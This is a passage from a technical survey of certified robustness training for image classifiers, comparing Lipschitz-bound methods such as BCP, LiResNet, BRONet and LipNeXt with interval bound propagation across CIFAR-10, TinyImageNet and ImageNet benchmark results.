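| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 4C3F | LMT | 56.49% | 49.83% | 37.20% |
| | | IBP | 34.50% | 31.79% | 24.39% |
| | | CAP | 60.14% | 55.67% | 50.29% |
| | | BCP | 63.88% | 58.75% | 49.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 6C2F | LMT | 63.05% | 58.32% | 38.11% |
| | | IBP | 32.96% | 31.08% | 23.42% |
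| | | CAP | 60.10% | 56.20% | 50.87% |
| | | BCP | 65.72% | 60.78% | 51.30% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 4C3F | LMT | 86.48% | 53.56% | 40.55% |
| | | CAP | 88.39% | 62.25% | 43.95% |
| | | BCP | 92.41% | 64.70% | 47.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 8C2F | BCP | 28.76% | 26.64% | 20.08% |

IBP comes last on CIFAR-10 by every measure, and a better verifier could not have changed that. IBP's loose bounds had already hurt training, so the 4C3F network trained with it classified only 31.79% of the images correctly under attack, below LMT's certified accuracy of 37.20%.

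LMT has a different weakness: going from 4C3F to 6C2F raised its clean accuracy by 6.6 percentage points but its certified accuracy by less than one. On a larger architecture, a wide residual network, it reached 61.33% clean accuracy but only 33.35% certified accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 56.39%, so the product bound may well have been too loose to certify many images that were in fact robust.

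BCP and CAP differed by at most 1.3 points in certified accuracy on all three CIFAR-10 architectures, but BCP's clean accuracy was 3.7 to 5.6 points higher. When Lee and colleagues tested at radii larger than the one used in training, BCP's certified accuracy fell slowly, while CAP's dropped sharply.

Lee and colleagues measured the box's contribution by comparing the worst-case shift in the logit differences with and without it. On average, the box reduced this shift by 45.8% on CIFAR-10, 55.4% on MNIST and 25.3% on TinyImageNet. With a tighter bound, training does not have to shrink the weights as much. In the *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020), they report that the network trained with the box was more accurate and had a Lipschitz constant 17.2% larger than that of a network trained without it.

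On TinyImageNet, LMT and IBP both learned to predict the same class for every image, and CAP could not scale to the dataset. Tsuzuku and colleagues expected this collapse at extremely large radii. It can also happen at a modest radius if the Lipschitz bound is loose, because the LMT loss depends on ε and the bound only through their product.

Each row of the table is one point on a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. When Lee and colleagues lowered the final weight on BCP's worst-case loss from 1 to 0.5, clean accuracy on 4C3F rose from about 66% to 70% and certified accuracy fell from about 50% to 42%. They also trained networks at seven radii from 30/255 to 42/255 and tested them all at 36/255, and BCP gave a better trade-off than LMT. They did not plot this trade-off for IBP, but its clean accuracy is so low that a different balance of the two losses would have to raise both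 clean and certified accuracy by a lot for IBP to catch up.

### Whether the test was fair to IBP

IBP was added to the comparison late, after a NeurIPS reviewer of *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020) asked for a test against it on ℓ2 perturbations. After seeing the results, the reviewer asked for them to be included in the final version.

The supplement doesn't explain how IBP handled an ℓ2 ball, and the choice matters. The crudest option is to enclose the ball in a box of half-width 36/255, but that box includes images far outside the ball, in which every pixel value has changed by 36 steps. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, describes a better option in a footnote. It bounds the change in each first-layer neuron by ε times the Euclidean length of the neuron's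 weight vector, then applies the ordinary interval rules to the later layers. The small example above uses this version of IBP. The IBP runs in the table covered a wide range of settings and used the code released with CROWN-IBP, which supports ℓ2 training.

So IBP probably got a reasonable version of the ℓ2 rule, although it was designed for a different norm. The quality of the training recipe is a separate question, which can be checked against the nine 4C3F networks that Lee and colleagues also trained with IBP in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. Their median certified accuracy was 23.68%, and the best was 26.68%. Zhang and colleagues got 26.66% from IBP on a four-layer network, so the ℓ∞ runs look normal for small networks of the time.

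Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, later improved IBP training by changing the initialisation and adding batch normalisation. They reached 34.97% certified accuracy at the same ℓ∞ radius, 11.3 points above the median of Lee and colleagues. If an equal gain were available in ℓ2, IBP on 4C3F would certify about 36% of images, still slightly below LMT and about 14 points below BCP. This is a rough estimate, and it is too high if part of the gain came from larger networks.

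In the ℓ∞ test, BCP had almost no advantage over IBP, with a median of 24.20%. The perturbations there fill a box instead of a ball, and the ball that encloses this box has a radius of √3072·ε, about 55 times ε, which is usually too large to tighten the bounds.

CROWN-IBP did much better than plain IBP. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons, then bounds the final margin with a linear relaxation that runs backward through the network. Huang and colleagues trained it in ℓ2 with its ℓ∞ settings unchanged, and it certified 41.9% of CIFAR-10 images on both 4C3F and 6C2F, more than LMT but less than BCP. On MNIST it certified only 41.3% of images but classified 80.4% correctly under attack, the highest of any method in their comparison, so a stronger verifier might have certified many more.

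A stronger verifier, which uses branch and bound, certified 51.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images on another 4C3F network, against 50.0% for BCP in the same comparison. That network was trained adversarially with a penalty that encourages each ReLU to stay either on or off. Its clean accuracy was seven points lower than BCP's, and verification took far longer. The failure in ℓ2 is therefore specific to training with plain intervals and doesn't extend to every method that uses intervals.

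### Local Lipschitz bounds in training

BCP still multiplies the ball's radius by each layer's full spectral norm, whatever the image. Huang and colleagues also use the box to reduce this factor. If the box shows that a ReLU stays off for every allowed perturbation, its output is constant, so they delete the corresponding row from the weight matrix before it and the corresponding column from the matrix after it. They then compute the spectral norms of the smaller matrices.

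The product of these reduced norms is a local Lipschitz bound, valid only near the given image. It cannot exceed the global product bound, because deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's spectral norm. In the small example with the idle neuron in the first pair, this bound gives the exact 0.424, whereas BCP certified only 0.030.

To create more constant neurons, Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at an upper threshold θ, which the network learns during training. A neuron whose input always stays above θ then also has a constant output. In their three-layer example, the first two weight matrices are diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, the last layer adds up the three neurons, and every threshold is 1. For the input (1, −1, 0) and a radius of 0.1, the first neuron receives between 2.7 and 3.3 and stays at its cap. The second receives between −2.2 and −1.8 and stays off. Only the third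 can vary, and its weight is 1 in every layer, so the local bound is 1, while the global product bound is 9√3, about 15.6.

The power method becomes harder to use because the reduced matrices differ for every image. Huang and colleagues store a separate starting vector for each image and layer, so that two iterations per training step are enough. When they started from random vectors, two iterations gave 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy, because the norms were underestimated during training and so training did not keep the true norms small. With ten iterations from a random start, certified accuracy rose to 51.6%.

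The local bound can replace the global one in existing training methods, and Huang and colleagues tested it with the losses from both BCP and GloRo. These are their results for 6C2F on CIFAR-10 at 36/255:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| GloRo with local bound | Capped ReLU | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% |
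| BCP with local bound | Capped ReLU | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Cayley (length-preserving layers) | MaxMin | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| BCP with local bound | Capped MaxMin | 77.4% | 60.7% |

With ReLUs, the local bound improved both clean and certified accuracy under either loss. The 54.3% is the best of three runs, which averaged 53.96%, so the average gain over BCP is a little under three points. Most of that gain depends on training with the bound, because when Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to a BCP network that was already trained, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

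The difference between the two bounds is small even after training. For the network with 54.3% certified accuracy, the global bound was 7.89 and the average local bound was 6.68. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, so using the local bound at test time added about three points. The larger improvement over BCP was in clean accuracy, which was five points higher.

Gains on the other datasets were uneven. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the local bound raised certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% for GloRo, but only from 47.9% to 48.7% for BCP. On TinyImageNet, GloRo's certified accuracy with ReLUs stayed at 13.2%, although its clean accuracy rose from 31.3% to 37.4%.

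These results and BCP's lead over LMT show that intervals are a useful supplement to a Lipschitz bound in ℓ2, even though training on intervals alone fails there. But the activation function mattered more than either refinement. MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller, so it discards neither. Switching from ReLU to MaxMin raised GloRo's certified accuracy by 9.1 points without any interval information. The MaxMin network with the local bound was only 1.5 points ahead of the Cayley network, which also uses MaxMin but relies on length-preserving layers and a global bound.

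## Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz: ℓ2 results from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Length-preserving layers like those of the Cayley network make the product bound much tighter. Networks built on this idea have since raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from about 60% to 73% without extra training data, and they can now be certified on ImageNet.

### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

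A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, so W rotates or reflects vectors without changing their Euclidean length. Its singular values, the factors by which it scales vectors along its main directions, all equal 1. The product bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is therefore 1, and input changes in every direction attain it.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm takes less computation and also gives 1-Lipschitz layers, but it guarantees only that the largest singular value is 1. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Both have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length. The margins shrink too, so the radius certified with the product bound is a tenth of what the exact Lipschitz constant would give. Prach and Lampert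 (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that both the forward signal and the backward gradient then fade as they pass through the network.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) shows that requiring orthogonal weights does not limit which functions a 1-Lipschitz network can compute if the network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. In any such network, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. An ideal classifier has this kind of gradient. Brau and colleagues explain that the best possible certificate at a point is its distance to the decision boundary, and that the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere.

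### Activations that use the whole allowance

The activation functions between the layers also have to preserve length. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but its output doesn't change while it is off, so the network's output can change less than the bound allows. Anil and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with spectral norms of at most 1 can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it computes a linear function. The same is true of any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately and never decreases.

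A ReLU network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the size of the loss. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the slope and half the certified radius.

MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs, computes the same function without loss. The scaled first layer gives (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a second layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. MaxMin only reorders values and the absolute value only flips signs, so both preserve the gradient's norm. Anil and colleagues show that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive when the spectral norms are bounded.

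### Building the layers

An ordinary gradient step does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal or 1-Lipschitz one inside the network. Convolutions are harder because they apply one small kernel at overlapping positions, and an orthogonal kernel does not make the whole operation orthogonal. Several methods use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, reports that many published designs handle only plain 3×3 convolutions, not the strided and dilated ones that common architectures need.

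#### Cayley, SOC and AOL

The Cayley transform and skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) both start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, for which Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing W switches the signs in front of A, which produces the inverse of W, so W is orthogonal. SOC uses the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

whose transpose, exp(−A), is again its inverse. The Cayley transform requires a matrix inversion. SOC cuts the series off after several terms, and each term costs another convolution.

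Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) need neither. They multiply column i of an unrestricted matrix P by

(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2),

and the result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The entries of PᵀP are the inner products of the columns. If the columns are perpendicular, the rule scales each of them to length 1 and the matrix becomes orthogonal. If they overlap, it shrinks them further. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, the factors are 1/√2 and 1/√3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41. Such a matrix limits the range of the network's outputs and makes a low loss harder to reach. Training therefore moves toward nearly perpendicular columns, although nothing in the method demands them.

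#### SLL and the return of the ReLU

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a single condition behind many of these designs. Let T be an invertible diagonal matrix such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Then both

W·T^(−1/2)·x + b and x − 2·W·T⁻¹·ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

are 1-Lipschitz functions of x. With the squared spectral norm of W on the diagonal of T, the first expression is division by the spectral norm. With AOL's sums there, it is AOL. The SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) use the second expression, a residual layer, with a weighted version of AOL's sums.

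The case against ReLUs applies to plain stacks of layers, but in this residual form a ReLU can preserve length. Let W be a single column w of length 1, with T = 1 and b = 0. If w·x is negative, the layer leaves x unchanged. If w·x is positive, the layer reflects x across the plane perpendicular to w. Either way, x keeps its length and its component along w becomes −|w·x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed region.

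### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

Residual connections made it possible to train much deeper ordinary networks, but they can make Lipschitz bounds loose. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the simple bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only when x and g(x) change in the same direction. For g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* by making g a single convolution and moving the activation outside the block. The sum x + g(x) is then a convolution, and the power method estimates its norm directly. Their LiResNet uses the GloRo approach, which includes the Lipschitz bound in the loss, rather than forcing layers to be orthogonal.

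On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.6% when its depth increased from 6 to 18 blocks. A conventional residual network stayed near 60% at every depth. A plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% to 59.2% at 12 blocks and did not converge at 18.

The second change was to the loss. The GloRo loss pushes away only the closest rival class, which Leino and colleagues considered an advantage. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that this becomes inefficient when there are many classes, because the closest rival keeps changing. Early in training, more than 30% of TinyImageNet images had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) loss works on all rivals together:

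loss = −ln( exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢ·K_yi) ).

Here y is the correct class, and K_yi bounds how fast the difference between logits y and i can change. The radius currently certified against class i is (f_y − fᵢ)/K_yi, and εᵢ is this radius clipped to the range from 0 to the target ε. Training treats εᵢ as a constant because otherwise fᵢ would cancel out of the formula whenever εᵢ is strictly between 0 and ε.

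Suppose the correct logit is 2.0, K is √2 for every rival and ε is 0.5, so the largest possible handicap is 0.71.

- A rival at 2.3 is ahead of the correct class and gets no handicap, so training first tries to correct the prediction.
- A rival at 1.8 rises to 2.0 and draws level.
- A rival at 0.5 gets the full handicap and rises to 1.21.

Lipschitz-margin training also raises every wrong logit, but always by the full amount. Replacing GloRo's two-term loss with EMMA improved LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

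### BRONet and limited capacity

BRONet gets its name from the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, define as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. The formula is exact, whereas SOC's shortened series can leave a layer with a constant slightly above 1. One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, so the network depends on stacking many of them.

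Lai and colleagues also argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every training image a wide margin. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss, and this bound rises as the network's capacity falls. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which proposes a replacement for MaxMin, likewise reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it.

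BRONet's logit annealing loss therefore stops working on images whose margins are already comfortable:

loss = −T·(1 − p)^β·ln p.

In this formula, p is the softmax probability of the correct class, computed after subtracting a fixed offset from its logit and dividing all logits by a temperature T. With the usual β of 5, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.59 at p = 0.1 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%.

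### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is the largest of these networks, with up to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues wanted to scale it up as others have scaled transformers, but attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They kept the general layout of modern image networks and replaced the parts whose Lipschitz constants are hard to bound or that take a lot of computation to keep orthogonal.

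#### Updates on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt has no unrestricted matrix to convert. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step moves them to another orthogonal matrix. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. It then updates the weights by multiplication,

X ← X·exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. The exponential of Δ is orthogonal, and so is its product with X.

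Computing an exact matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small learning rates, so Δ is small and a few terms of the series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. It adds the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger norms.

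In a plane that exp(Δ) would rotate by an angle θ, the three terms of the shortest version stretch vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4), or about 1 + θ⁴/8. A norm of 0.05 limits θ to 0.035, so one step stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate because the truncation never shrinks vectors. To correct them, LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ once per epoch and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

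LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that periodically averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt instead adds up the Δs of the intervening steps, returns to the earlier weights and applies half of the sum. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.4% without Lookahead, and to 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch.

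#### Shifts in place of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. One option that takes little compute is a convolution that treats each channel separately. Hu and colleagues show that if such a convolution wraps around the image edges and preserves length, its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution can therefore only shift the channel and perhaps flip its sign.

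This follows because a linear map that preserves all lengths also keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Two images that each have one lit pixel, at different positions, are perpendicular as vectors, and their outputs are copies of the kernel, one shifted relative to the other. If the kernel had several nonzero entries, some shift would make the copies overlap at just one point, where the last nonzero entry of one meets the first nonzero entry of the other. The inner product of the outputs would then be the product of those two entries, so the outputs could not be perpendicular. This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k×k kernel. In an image three pixels wide, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. Hu and colleagues miss this exception, but it does not affect networks of realistic size.

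LipNeXt shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, with one sixteenth moving in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels before the shift, and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterward, so the shift does not always move the same features. Without shifts, certified accuracy at 36/255 drops to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gives 67.4%, perhaps because information about the features' original positions is then lost.

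Wrapping the edges preserves length but makes opposite sides of the image adjacent. Filling the edges with zeros loses some length but gives the network some information about position. LipNeXt wraps the edges and adds a trainable position signal to the input of each block. This gives the 73.2%, compared with 72.1% for wrapping alone and 72.6% for zeros with the position signal.

#### β-Abs and ℓ2 pooling

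After the shift, each block applies another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and then uses an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. Rotating two values a and b gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives max(a, b) and min(a, b). The advantage of β-Abs is its adjustable β, but the gain is small, with 73.2% at the default of 0.75 compared with 72.7% for MaxMin.

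At the end of the network, ℓ2 pooling reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. The vector of these numbers has the same ℓ2 norm as the whole feature map. Average pooling would keep only the part of each channel that is constant across the image.

### Results on the smaller datasets

These are the CIFAR-10 results without generated training images. Lai and colleagues reran LiResNet for this comparison and took the older results from the literature.

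| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
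| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

From Cayley to the larger LipNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 10.4 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 11.8, so the newer networks did not sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness. AOL did sacrifice it, with clean accuracy 13.4 points below the larger LipNeXt's, but it still has the best certified accuracy at 108/255, 5.7 points above that network's. Prach and Lampert trained AOL with an offset and a temperature in the loss, and Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature helps at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. The two LipNeXt networks show a milder version of the same trade-off, with the smaller one ahead at 72/255 and 108/255.

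The SLL row is somewhat uncertain. Araujo and colleagues have since reported that an implementation error made their original results inaccurate, and published comparisons give either 64.8% or 65.8% for this network at 36/255.

The method of making layers orthogonal affects certified accuracy less than it appears to from the table. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture, with the same loss and the same generated data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, even though some networks had fewer layers because of memory limits. The Cayley version reached 77.7%. Architecture, loss, size and data therefore explain most of the improvement since 2021.

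The certificates are still not exact. For a smaller BRONet, an attack left 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified at radius 36/255, while its certified accuracy was 69.9%. At 108/255, the figures were 62.6% and 40.4%. The gap widens from 6 to 22 points as the radius grows, though part of it may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed.

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have more classes and lower scores:

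| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| | AOL | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% |
| | LiResNet | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | LiResNet | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
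| | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt, 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On TinyImageNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues originally reported 44.6% clean and 30.6% certified accuracy for LiResNet, well above the rerun results in this table. By the original figures, BRONet did not improve on LiResNet at 36/255, but LipNeXt leads with either set of figures.

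Further enlarging LipNeXt on the CIFAR datasets raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, until Hu and colleagues added images produced by a diffusion model to the training set:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
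| | LipNeXt, 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| | LipNeXt, 512M | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

The extra images added 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255 for the 256M LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, more than any single change of layer or loss.

### ImageNet and the scaling tests

Hu, Zou and colleagues obtained the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet in 2023 and could certify its 50,000 validation images in under a minute. LipNeXt uses a separate network for each of the two standard radii, trained with a maximum radius 1.5 times the test radius.

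| Network | Generated data | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, 86M | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 86M | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 1B | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2B | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 1B | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
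| LipNeXt, 2B | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet trained with generated data, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy. Its advantage is clearer still at radius 1, where its clean accuracy is more than double LiResNet's and its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher.

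Most of BRONet's gain over a LiResNet on ImageNet came from its loss function, logit annealing, which added 1.3 points to the LiResNet's 35.3% certified accuracy. Norm-preserving pooling and then the BRO layers each added another 0.5 points.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of size on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1:

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
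| 32 | 1024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2048 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helps much less. Going from 32 to 64 layers adds 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 adds nothing more.

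In a third test, Hu and colleagues compared five network shapes with about a billion parameters each. Certified accuracy ranged from 28.6% to 30.0%, and they concluded that 32 layers is the best depth. That conclusion is shaky because the network with 128 layers and a width of 2048 had 26.8% certified accuracy in the depth test but 28.9% in this one. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the 1.4-point range among the five shapes.

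### Later work and the missing IBP entries

No result from later in 2026 appears to exceed LipNeXt's on these benchmarks. Some newer work applies the same layers to other tasks. For instance, *LipSSD* (2026) builds an object detector from orthogonal blocks and keeps all singular values close to 1 to limit vanishing gradients.

IBP-based training has no competitive result on any of these ℓ2 benchmarks. Lai and colleagues list IBP methods only in a separate comparison at ℓ∞ radii. The closest IBP-based figure for CIFAR-10 at 36/255 is still CROWN-IBP's 41.9%, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt. The CROWN-IBP network was older and far smaller, so not all of the gap is due to the training method.

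Running IBP on a network like LipNeXt would not close the gap, because orthogonal layers can widen IBP boxes, as in the small two-input example. This widening grows with the number of neurons, and a single orthogonal layer with 1,024 neurons can make a box up to 32 times as wide.

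## Small ℓ∞ radii: where IBP-based training leads

In the ℓ∞ norm, the allowed perturbations form a box, and IBP propagates boxes. IBP-based training has its clearest lead over Lipschitz methods in this norm, at small radii. The usual tests are CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 at 1/255. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with images shrunk to 64×64 pixels and all 1,000 classes kept.

The strongest Lipschitz method on these tests is SortNet, a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm by construction. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

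| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 15.96 / 6.13 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 16.23 / 8.73 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 28.64 / 21.58 | none |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 20.33 / 12.39 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 30.63 / 22.31 | none |
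| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet figures come from CTBENCH, for which Mao and colleagues retrained the IBP-based methods using the same code, seven-layer convolutional architecture and verifier. The SortNet, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP rows and the ImageNet64 column come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023). They took the ImageNet64 figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP from papers published in 2018 and 2020, so better tuning might raise both figures.

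MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 7.5 points higher than SortNet's on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 points higher on TinyImageNet, and its clean accuracy is more than ten points higher on both. Plain IBP is one point behind SortNet on CIFAR-10 and less than two points ahead on TinyImageNet, so the advantage comes from what researchers have added to IBP.

### Why plain IBP over-regularizes

Training over-regularizes a network when it restricts the weights more than robustness requires. The ten-layer network of five pairs from the earlier worked example shows how IBP does this. At the input (0.9, 0.3) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, no perturbation can bring the gap between the two logits below 0.5, so the network is robust and its worst-case loss is 0.47. IBP guarantees only a gap of 0.6 − 32 · 0.05 = −1.0, which gives a loss of 1.31. The difference in loss comes entirely from the looseness of the bound, but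 gradient descent still changes the weights to remove it, as it would for a real weakness.

The resulting network is easy to verify but not very robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network in CTBENCH has a certified accuracy of 55.99% and classifies 56.10% of images correctly under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.11 points. An adversarially trained network classifies 72.41% correctly under attack.

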